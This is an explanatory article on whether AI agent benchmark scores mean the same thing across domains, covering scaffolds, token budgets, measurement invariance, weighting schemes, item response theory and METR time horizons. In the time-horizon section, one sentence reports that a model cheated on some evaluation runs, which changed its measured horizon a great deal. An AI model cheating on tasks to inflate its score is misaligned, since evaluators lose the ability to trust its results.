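| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The information given to the agent had the largest effect on the score in all three tasks. How much larger depends on the levels the researchers chose, because going from no help to a full recipe is a big change, while the three models come from one family. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most and information came second. Still, the information a benchmark gives the agent can clearly affect the score more than switching models does, and two domains will rarely provide equally helpful information.

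Information can even determine whether two domains have equal scores. Wang, Jung and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model on the same ProfBench tasks in three conditions:

| What o3 received | Chemistry | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 55.4% | 43.4% |
| The question and web search | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| The question and documents chosen by experts | 61.8% | 60.9% |

In the first row, o3 scores 12 points higher in chemistry than in finance, but from the second row alone it might seem equally good at both. Finance tasks often depend on particular figures, such as those in a company's latest accounts, and models without the documents commonly asked the user for them.

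Scores also depend on the software around the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed between 8 and 11 of the same 15 tau-bench retail tasks, depending on which of four kinds of controlling software it used. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a study of SWE-bench Verified in which changing this software shifted a single model's score by as much as 30 percentage points. Dong and colleagues therefore conclude that scores are comparable only if evaluators fix and disclose the versions of the operating system, the applications and the agent's software. This is feasible within one benchmark but may be impossible across domains, because a coding agent and a financial analysis agent need different tools.

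### Computing budgets and equal gains

Most evaluations also limit how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) an agent can use. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this limit step by step on several benchmarks. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench's medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual limit. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

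Suppose an agent scores 60% in both software and medicine with 1 million tokens, and a larger budget raises only its software score, to 75%. Whether the agent is equally good at both then depends on the token limit the evaluators set. Using the same limit in both domains doesn't solve the problem. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for cyber and software tasks rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A single limit would therefore cut off more runs in a domain with longer tasks.

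The token budget also affects how fast agents appear to improve. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For models released over the past year, this length grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If one domain uses the smaller budget and another the larger, agents could seem to improve faster in the second for that reason alone.

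Even when the budgets are suitable, equal score gains in two domains may not mean equal improvement. Suppose an agent's old version could finish tasks that take a person up to one hour, and its new version can finish tasks that take up to two, in both software and finance. If 30 of the 100 software tasks take between one and two hours but only 5 of the 100 finance tasks do, the software score rises by about 30 points and the finance score by about 5. The improvement is the same in both domains, but the score gain depends on how many one-to-two-hour tasks the task writers included.

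### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each result, whatever group they belong to. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains that psychologists use the idea to check whether a test is biased, for example against people who aren't native speakers of its language. For an item on the test, an ability $\theta$ and a group $g$, the condition is

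$$P(\text{pass}\mid\theta,g)=P(\text{pass}\mid\theta)$$

An item that breaks this condition has differential item functioning. Suppose two agents are equally good at financial analysis, and one task supplies a company's accounts as scanned pages. The first agent's software turns scans into text and the second's doesn't. A common model of test results gives the chance of passing an item of difficulty $b$ as

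$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

If the first agent's ability equals the item's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. If the scans make the item 1.5 units harder for the second agent, its chance is only 18%. The two agents are equally good analysts, so the gap comes from something the test wasn't meant to measure.

Whether an item that requires reading scans is fair depends on what the benchmark compares. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes comparisons of models, which need the same surrounding software, from comparisons of complete agent systems, which can each use their own. The item is fair for choosing a product to analyse real accounts, because reading scans is part of that job, but it is biased for comparing the language models inside those products.

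A difference in average scores isn't enough to show that a test is biased. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looks for differential item functioning in HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Models available only through a company's service passed 77.6% of items on average, and models that are more or less openly available passed 50.7%. The first group may just be better at refusing. An item is suspect only if models from the two groups with the same overall ability to refuse have different chances of passing it.

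*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English test questions with their translations. It found differential functioning in 48.3% of items on MGSM, a school mathematics test, and 31.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Across both tests, the chance of a correct answer typically shifted by about 22 percentage points. The paper studied single questions rather than agent tasks, but if translation alone can change a question's difficulty that much, it is risky to assume that a repair task and a valuation task measure ability on the same scale.

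There is much less evidence for agents, partly because the method needs many test-takers. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item properties well, and the nine benchmarks on the HAL leaderboard cover between 13 and 34 models each. Even with enough agents, the method can show whether the finance test treats two groups of agents alike, but not whether 70% in finance means the same as 70% in software, because the two tests share no items.

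### Why rankings can hold up when levels don't

A simple model shows why claims about rank are easier to support. Let the score of agent $a$ in domain $d$ be

$$s_{ad}=\alpha_a+\delta_d+\gamma_{ad}$$

Here $\alpha_a$ is the agent's general ability, $\delta_d$ is how easy the domain's tasks and scoring are, and $\gamma_{ad}$ is any special strength or weakness of that agent in that domain. Comparing agents A and B in one domain gives

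$$s_{Ad}-s_{Bd}=(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+(\gamma_{Ad}-\gamma_{Bd})$$

The domain's easiness has cancelled out. Comparing agent A's scores in domains $d$ and $e$ gives

$$s_{Ad}-s_{Ae}=(\delta_d-\delta_e)+(\gamma_{Ad}-\gamma_{Ae})$$

Comparing one agent's scores in two domains cancels out its general ability, but not the difference in how easy the tests are. Equal scores might mean that the agent is equally good at both kinds of work, or that it is weaker in the domain with the easier test.

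Suppose three agents score 70, 60 and 50 in both software and finance. A stricter finance rubric would lower each finance score by 30 points, to 40, 30 and 20. The agents would still rank in the same order in both domains, so even a perfect rank correlation cannot show whether a 70 in software is equivalent to a 70 or a 40 in finance.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used subsets of tasks from eight agent benchmarks to predict results on the full benchmarks. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in all its tests, but the share of score variation that the predictions explained fell from 90% to 65% when the controlling software changed.

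### ProfBench's case against equalising domains

Wang, Jung and colleagues gave each ProfBench domain the same number of tasks, but they did not adjust the domains to be equally hard so that score levels would be comparable. They wanted the tasks to reflect real professional work. They also argue that removing the hardest tasks would discard some of the most informative ones, that relaxing the rubrics would inflate scores in the more complex sciences, and that reweighting would introduce arbitrary numbers and make the score less transparent. They therefore report every domain's score next to the overall one.

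They also checked whether the domains' unequal difficulty distorted comparisons between models. When they divided each score by the best score in its domain, the spread was similar in all four domains, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.11. The correlation between each domain's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.85 for physics, 0.79 for chemistry, 0.91 for finance and 0.89 for consulting. They conclude that the overall score reflects models' abilities in all four domains.

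The correlations with the overall score are inflated because each domain is part of that score. When the domains are compared directly, using the published scores of the same 15 models, finance and consulting rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91, but the other five pairs of domains have correlations of only 0.61 to 0.73. Grok 4 is 4th in chemistry and 14th in physics, and gpt-oss-120b is 11th in chemistry and 3rd in physics. The similar spreads don't show that the domains agree, since two domains can have the same spread and rank the models in opposite orders.

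Even so, the argument against forced equalisation seems right. GPT-5 came first in three domains and was within the noise of first place in physics, and this was clear without making physics easier. Equalising scores would also hide any real difference in how well models perform across domains. But these results only support claims about rank. They leave open whether GPT-5's 49.3% in physics represents less skill than its 80.0% in consulting.

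### When the order changes too

Rankings are robust only to differences that affect all agents alike. In AlphaEval's finance tasks, the choice of agent product reversed the order of two models:

| Agent product | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70.4 | 38.6 |
| Codex | 46.0 | 62.8 |

Each model did better in the product made by its own developer. So it is reasonable to claim that Claude Code with Opus beats Codex with GPT-5.2 at these finance tasks, but not that Opus is better than GPT-5.2 at finance.

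*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference across 22 benchmarks. It estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete systems had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, while those of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability for ranking models by less than 0.1. Most of HAL's benchmarks had been run with only two or three kinds of controlling software, so nobody knows how the models would rank with others.

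A model that ranks higher overall can also rank lower on some kinds of task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models whose totals differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One did better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction, so the totals wouldn't help someone choose between them for either task.

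### How weights decide an overall ranking

A single ranking across domains needs weights. Suppose agent A scores 90 in software and 40 in finance, and agent B scores 70 and 55:

| Weights (software : finance) | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 65.0 | 62.5 | A |
| 1 : 2 | 56.7 | 60.0 | B |

B scores higher overall once finance has more than four-sevenths of the weight, or about 57%. Even if every score in the example is accurate, which agent is better overall depends on how much each kind of work matters to the person asking.

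An equally weighted average depends on how the benchmark's builders divide it into domains. If they split finance into investment research and accounting, and each agent's score in both is the same as its original finance score, equal weights for the three domains put B ahead, 60.0 to 56.7. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges this weakness in its own method for combining benchmarks, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight.

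AlphaEval averages the task scores within each domain, then weights the six domains equally. Lu, Xu and colleagues argue that an agent ready for production needs to be competent in all of them. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement has 23, so a human-resources task counts about twice as much as a procurement task. But equal weighting stops the largest domain from dominating the overall score just because its tasks were easier to collect.

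An average doesn't require competence in every domain. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 has the highest overall score, 64.4, despite scoring only 35.9 in human resources, because its 83.4 in procurement offsets that. If the goal is competence in every domain, a minimum score in each would fit it better. Equal weights also don't give the domains equal influence on the ranking. Procurement scores range from 30.9 to 88.1 and human-resources scores only from 20.2 to 38.9, so procurement affects the ranking much more.

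Lu, Xu and colleagues also weight the domains by what it would cost to have people do the work, and this changes the order of some agents:

| Agent | Equal domain weights | Estimated value of work |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | $86,000–129,000 |
| Claude Code with Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | $89,000–133,000 |

Gemini did better in finance and software, which accounts for about 39% of the estimated working hours but only a sixth of the equal-weight score. The dollar figures are rough. Experts cut the first estimate for the software tasks from 2,458 hours to 946. The calculation also assumes that work scoring 50% has half the value, which is doubtful for an app that doesn't work. Lu, Xu and colleagues advise companies to choose an agent according to the mix of work they have. A company that mainly does financial analysis, for example, should give most weight to the finance score.

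## Putting domains on a common scale

A company can weight each domain by how much of that work it does, but the scores it adds up may still mean different things. Several methods try to solve this by replacing the raw percentage with a score relative to a reference point, such as other agents, professionals, the time a person would need, or estimated task difficulty.

### Standardising by the spread among agents

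A standard score measures how far an agent is above or below the average agent in a domain. If $s_{ad}$ is the score of agent $a$ in domain $d$, and $\bar s_d$ and $SD_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' scores there, then

$$z_{ad}=\frac{s_{ad}-\bar s_d}{SD_d}$$

Suppose five agents score 78, 77, 76, 75 and 74 in software, and 80, 65, 50, 35 and 20 in finance. The top agent in each domain has a standard score of +1.41. But with 100 tasks, a software score of 78% has a standard error of about four points, so the order of the five software scores could be due to chance. Standardising makes the four-point range in software, which may be noise, equal to the 60-point range in finance.

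The result also depends on which other agents are in the pool. If a sixth agent joins and scores 46 in software, the leader's standard score falls from 1.41 to 0.62, although its work hasn't changed. And because every domain's average becomes zero, standard scores can't show that agents in general are worse at finance. They work for claims about how agents rank within a fixed set.

### Scoring against people

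A human baseline gives the scale two fixed points. If $s_0$ is the score an agent can get without any skill and $s_H$ is the score of skilled people, the human-referenced score is

$$h=\frac{s-s_0}{s_H-s_0}$$

The do-nothing agent scored 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks. If trained airline staff would score 90%, an agent that scores 64% covers 26 of the 52 points between those two scores, so its rescaled score is 0.5. If an unskilled agent would score zero on a finance benchmark and analysts would score 80%, the same 64% would be rescaled to 0.8. The clipped log-ratio score uses similar fixed points for quantities such as speed.

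This method assumes that the people are equally skilled in each domain and work under similar conditions. Comparing an agent with new recruits in one domain and specialists in another would make the agent look better in the first. People also fail some tasks, and they completed only 72.36% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, uses that figure to adjust its estimates of how long those tasks take.

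OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with professionals directly. Its tasks come from 44 occupations. Experts see two pieces of work for the same task, one by a model and one by a professional, without knowing which is which. They choose the better one or call it a tie. With $w$ wins and $t$ ties in $n$ comparisons, one common formula is

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{w+t/2}{n}$$

A model with 35 wins, 20 ties and 45 losses has a win rate of 45% by this formula. Its work was at least as good as the professional's in 55% of comparisons and better in 35%. Whether it has reached "parity" therefore depends on how one counts ties.

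Win rates suit reports and slide decks, but they don't measure how much better the winner was. Winning on a slightly neater layout counts the same as winning because the other output reached the wrong conclusion, and a model that usually wins may still do serious damage when it loses. Equal win rates in accounting and design are also weak evidence of equal skill if the model was compared with excellent accountants and average designers.

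### Task length in human working time

METR's time horizons measure difficulty in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. It isn't the time the agent itself spends. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $h$ is now the horizon, then

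$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and on METR's software tasks it is roughly 0.6. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without redoing much of it, would be only 24 minutes.

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from published results on nine benchmarks. These figures describe models from the first half of 2025:

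| Kind of work | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The gap between software and computer use is so large that errors in the human times probably can't explain it. Smaller gaps are less trustworthy because the times come from different kinds of people. METR mostly timed professionals for software, but used the length of recorded demonstrations for OSWorld. For a mathematics contest, one researcher estimated how long a strong student would take. Using a top contestant's faster times would shorten the models' horizons.

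Some of the benchmarks published only overall scores, so METR had to assume that the slope $\beta$ was 0.6, as it was for software. When METR tried the same assumption on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose true slope is much steeper, the horizons appeared to grow faster than they really did.

The method also works only if human time predicts difficulty. Video length, used as a stand-in for human time, hardly does. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because length has so little effect. METR therefore leaves out a benchmark if $\beta$ is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites another study in which human time predicted AI success poorly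 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Even within software, equal multiples of a model's time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing for a nonlinear relationship between time and difficulty. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the range of task lengths with similar difficulty is different in finance, the same tenfold increase could represent quite different progress there.

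Recent horizons for software are much longer and harder to measure. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

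METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 24 times as long as the 100 minutes typical of software in the 2025 comparison, so the gaps between domains may have changed a lot too.

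### Item response theory

A time horizon is a special case of item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, is the formula used earlier for the scanned accounts, in which the chance of passing depends on the agent's ability $\theta$ minus the task's difficulty $b$. That chance rises with ability along an S-shaped logistic curve, from near 0% when the task is far too hard, through 50% when ability equals difficulty, to near 100% when the task is easy. For an agent with ability 1.2 and a task of difficulty 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 69%.

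The abilities and difficulties are estimates, chosen to best fit the record of which agents passed which tasks. Only the differences between them matter, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each probability unchanged. An ability of zero therefore doesn't mean "no ability", and the numbers have no natural unit.

Unlike a plain average, the model can compare agents that attempted different tasks, as long as there is enough overlap. But it assumes that if one task is harder than another for one agent, it is harder for all of them. An agent that is excellent at finance and poor at software breaks this assumption if both kinds of task are in the same model.

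### One scale for models and benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, using only average scores. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so scores climb quickly once models reach that level. To fix the scale, the researchers set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

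Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gave capability estimates of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of about 71% for GPT-5 and 30% for GPT-4o. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit explained an average of 71% of the variation.

The capability scale also matches time horizons fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes. Converting scores to time horizons makes them easier to interpret, but most of METR's tasks come from software, so the converted horizon doesn't apply to other kinds of work.

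Splitting a benchmark doubles its weight, the flaw mentioned earlier, because the statistical model averages across benchmarks. Fitting it minimises the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and each benchmark contributes one gap per language model. If someone divides a coding benchmark into two similar halves, the same gap enters the sum twice. Suppose a language model's coding score suggests a capability of 2.0 and its vision score suggests 1.4. With equal weights, the estimate is about 1.7. After the split, it rises to about 1.8 without any new testing. The researchers recommend using results on individual questions where available.

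The curve also runs from 0% to 100%, but random guessing on four-option questions gets 25%, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. For new benchmarks that nearly every model fails, the estimated difficulty is probably too high.

### Separating the model from its software

Agents complicate this approach because their scores also depend on the controlling software, or scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each language model and each scaffold its own ability and add the two:

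$$P=\sigma(\theta_{\text{model}}+\theta_{\text{scaffold}}-b_{\text{task}})$$

Few complete agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do. By separating each agent's model from its scaffold, the researchers can therefore connect leaderboards that share hardly any agents. They also predict the difficulty of new tasks from the task description, reference solution, tests and surrounding code.

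The measure of success, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen pass has a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The simple baseline predicts from average success rates, and the upper limit comes from a model given the results it has to predict.

| What was new | Coding benchmark | Simple baseline | Prediction | Upper limit |
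|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| A whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| A whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

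A baseline that ignores the agent already reaches about 0.85, because most agents pass easy tasks and fail hard ones. This makes the results for new agents less impressive than they look. The "new" agents were also combinations of models and scaffolds that the system had already seen separately.

Predicting ability reduces the number of tasks needed for testing. For 30 new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the ability predicted before any testing was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

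Adding the two abilities assumes that a better scaffold helps every model by the same amount in log-odds. This seems to work on the two benchmarks where scaffolds vary. But adding separate abilities cannot produce AlphaEval's finance results, in which each model did better in its own developer's product. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption may fail as companies train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

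The fit shows that one number summarises performance on these coding tasks reasonably well, but it doesn't show that agents have one ability that covers all domains. All four benchmarks involve code, and an agent that can navigate a repository and run tests has an advantage on each of them. The fit contains no information about investment reports or customer service. AUC also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. Predictions that were all 20 percentage points too high would get the same AUC, so even a good result can't show that score levels are comparable.

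### When two tests are interchangeable

Educational testers have a name for converting scores so that it makes no difference which test someone took: equating. They require at least three things:

- **The same construct.** Both tests must measure the same ability.
- **Similar reliability.** If one test is much noisier, a weak candidate should prefer it, because a lucky result is more likely.
- **A link that holds across groups.** The conversion should be the same whether one calculates it from men or women, or from one school system or another.

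When tests fall short of this, testers can still publish a table that matches scores by rank. American universities use such tables for the SAT and the ACT, two admissions tests with different content. The tables help them compare applicants, but a student wouldn't necessarily get the matching score on the other test.

Software and finance benchmarks fail the first requirement almost by definition. They can easily fail the second too, since Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of model rankings varies widely between benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone* provides evidence that benchmarks can also fail the third. Several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests work with images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. A table for converting coding scores into image scores would therefore depend on which developers'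 models were used to build it.

One of the two main ways to link two tests is to include some of the same tasks in both. Suppose old agents take version 1 of a software benchmark and new agents take version 2, and both groups average 60%. On the 20 tasks in both versions, the old agents average 50% and the new ones 70%. The new agents are better, so version 2 must be harder. This works well between versions of a benchmark, but software repair and company valuation have no tasks in common. A mixed task, such as writing code for a financial model, would measure some combination of the two skills.

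The other way is to run the same agents on both tests, as *A Rosetta Stone* does to connect benchmarks. Suppose ten agents average 60% in software and 30% in finance. One could then match a software score of 60% with a finance score of 30%. But, as with GPT-5's scores in physics and consulting, one can't tell from these scores whether the finance test is harder or the agents are worse at finance.

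A statistical model with a single capability per agent can't represent a general weakness at finance, so it attributes the whole gap to the difficulty of the finance benchmark. Testing professionals from both fields would help if there were good reason to think they were equally skilled.

### One number or a profile

A single capability score is still useful because it can track progress over many years, even as old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, and it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. An analysis that *A Rosetta Stone* cites found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to general capability, and the second was high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a combination typical of Claude models.

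For someone choosing an agent, that second number may matter more than a small lead on the first. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie on Epoch's overall index, which uses the same approach as *A Rosetta Stone*. On tasks from Epoch's staff, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

METR's November update shows a similar problem with relying on one kind of task. Horizons kept growing on work that software can check. But METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An average over mostly checkable tasks could hide these weaknesses, which a profile would show.

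In a profile, each domain's score is noisier than the overall score because it comes from fewer tasks. With 20 domains, an agent may look unusually strong in one of them by chance. Publishing an uncertainty interval for each domain would help readers avoid mistaking such a result for real strength.

### Weighting tasks by what companies will do with the score

An overall score also influences what AI companies work on. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask which weights would lead a company to make the most socially useful improvements. They model a benchmark designer who publishes the weights and a company that then decides where to spend its effort. For a single test item, the best weight is

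$$v^*=\frac{xw}{x+rs}$$

Here $w$ is the social value of better performance on the item, and $x$ is how easily the company can improve that performance. The variance $s$ measures how much the result depends on luck, such as random differences between training runs, and $r$ is the company's aversion to risk.

Suppose two items both have a social value of 0.8, and $r$ is 1. If the first is easy to improve and has little noise ($x=4$, $s=1$), its weight is 0.64. If the second is hard to improve and noisy ($x=1$, $s=4$), its weight is 0.16. Without noise ($s=0$), each item's weight would equal its social value, however hard it is to improve.

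Haupt and colleagues estimated the three quantities for questions from standard language-model tests. They estimated social value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate or assist with. Each of the 52 mathematics questions had lower value on both measures than at least one general-knowledge question. Training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance for 50.3% of questions, reinforcement learning for 35.4%, and more pretraining for 14.3%. After adjusting for difficulty, they found that HellaSwag, whose wrong answers are deliberately plausible, was about three times as noisy as the general-knowledge test MMLU.

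The low value of mathematics depends on whose preferences count. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out consumers, scientific users and long-term innovation. They also use data from short questions and models far smaller than today's leading ones, and they don't calculate a final set of weights. The formula is more useful as a guide to what a designer should consider than as a ready-made way to combine agent benchmarks.

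It also serves a different purpose from a buyer's. A task on which performance is hard to improve may deserve little weight as an incentive, but it may be the most important result for an airline that needs its agent to do that task tomorrow.

### Matching the method to the decision

| Decision | Suitable method | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent leads in each domain | Raw or standard scores for the same set of agents | Whether the gaps are larger than chance |
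| Whether an agent can do work that people now do | Human baseline or win rate | Who the people were, and how bad the agent's failures are |
| How long a task to hand over | An 80% or higher time horizon for that kind of work | Whether human time predicts difficulty there |
| How models compare when they took different benchmarks | A statistical model of ability and difficulty | Whether some developers' models depart from its predictions |
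| Which agent to buy | A profile, weighted by the buyer's own mix of work | Whether the scores are for the complete product |
| What companies should improve next | Weights based on social value, improvability and variance | Whose idea of social value the weights use |

Human-referenced methods come closest to supporting the claim that an agent is equally good at software and finance. Evaluators can at least test whether the agent does as well in each field as a professional with five years' experience in it. They would have to recruit professionals with comparable experience from both fields, give them the same information and tools as the agent, and let them work under realistic time limits.
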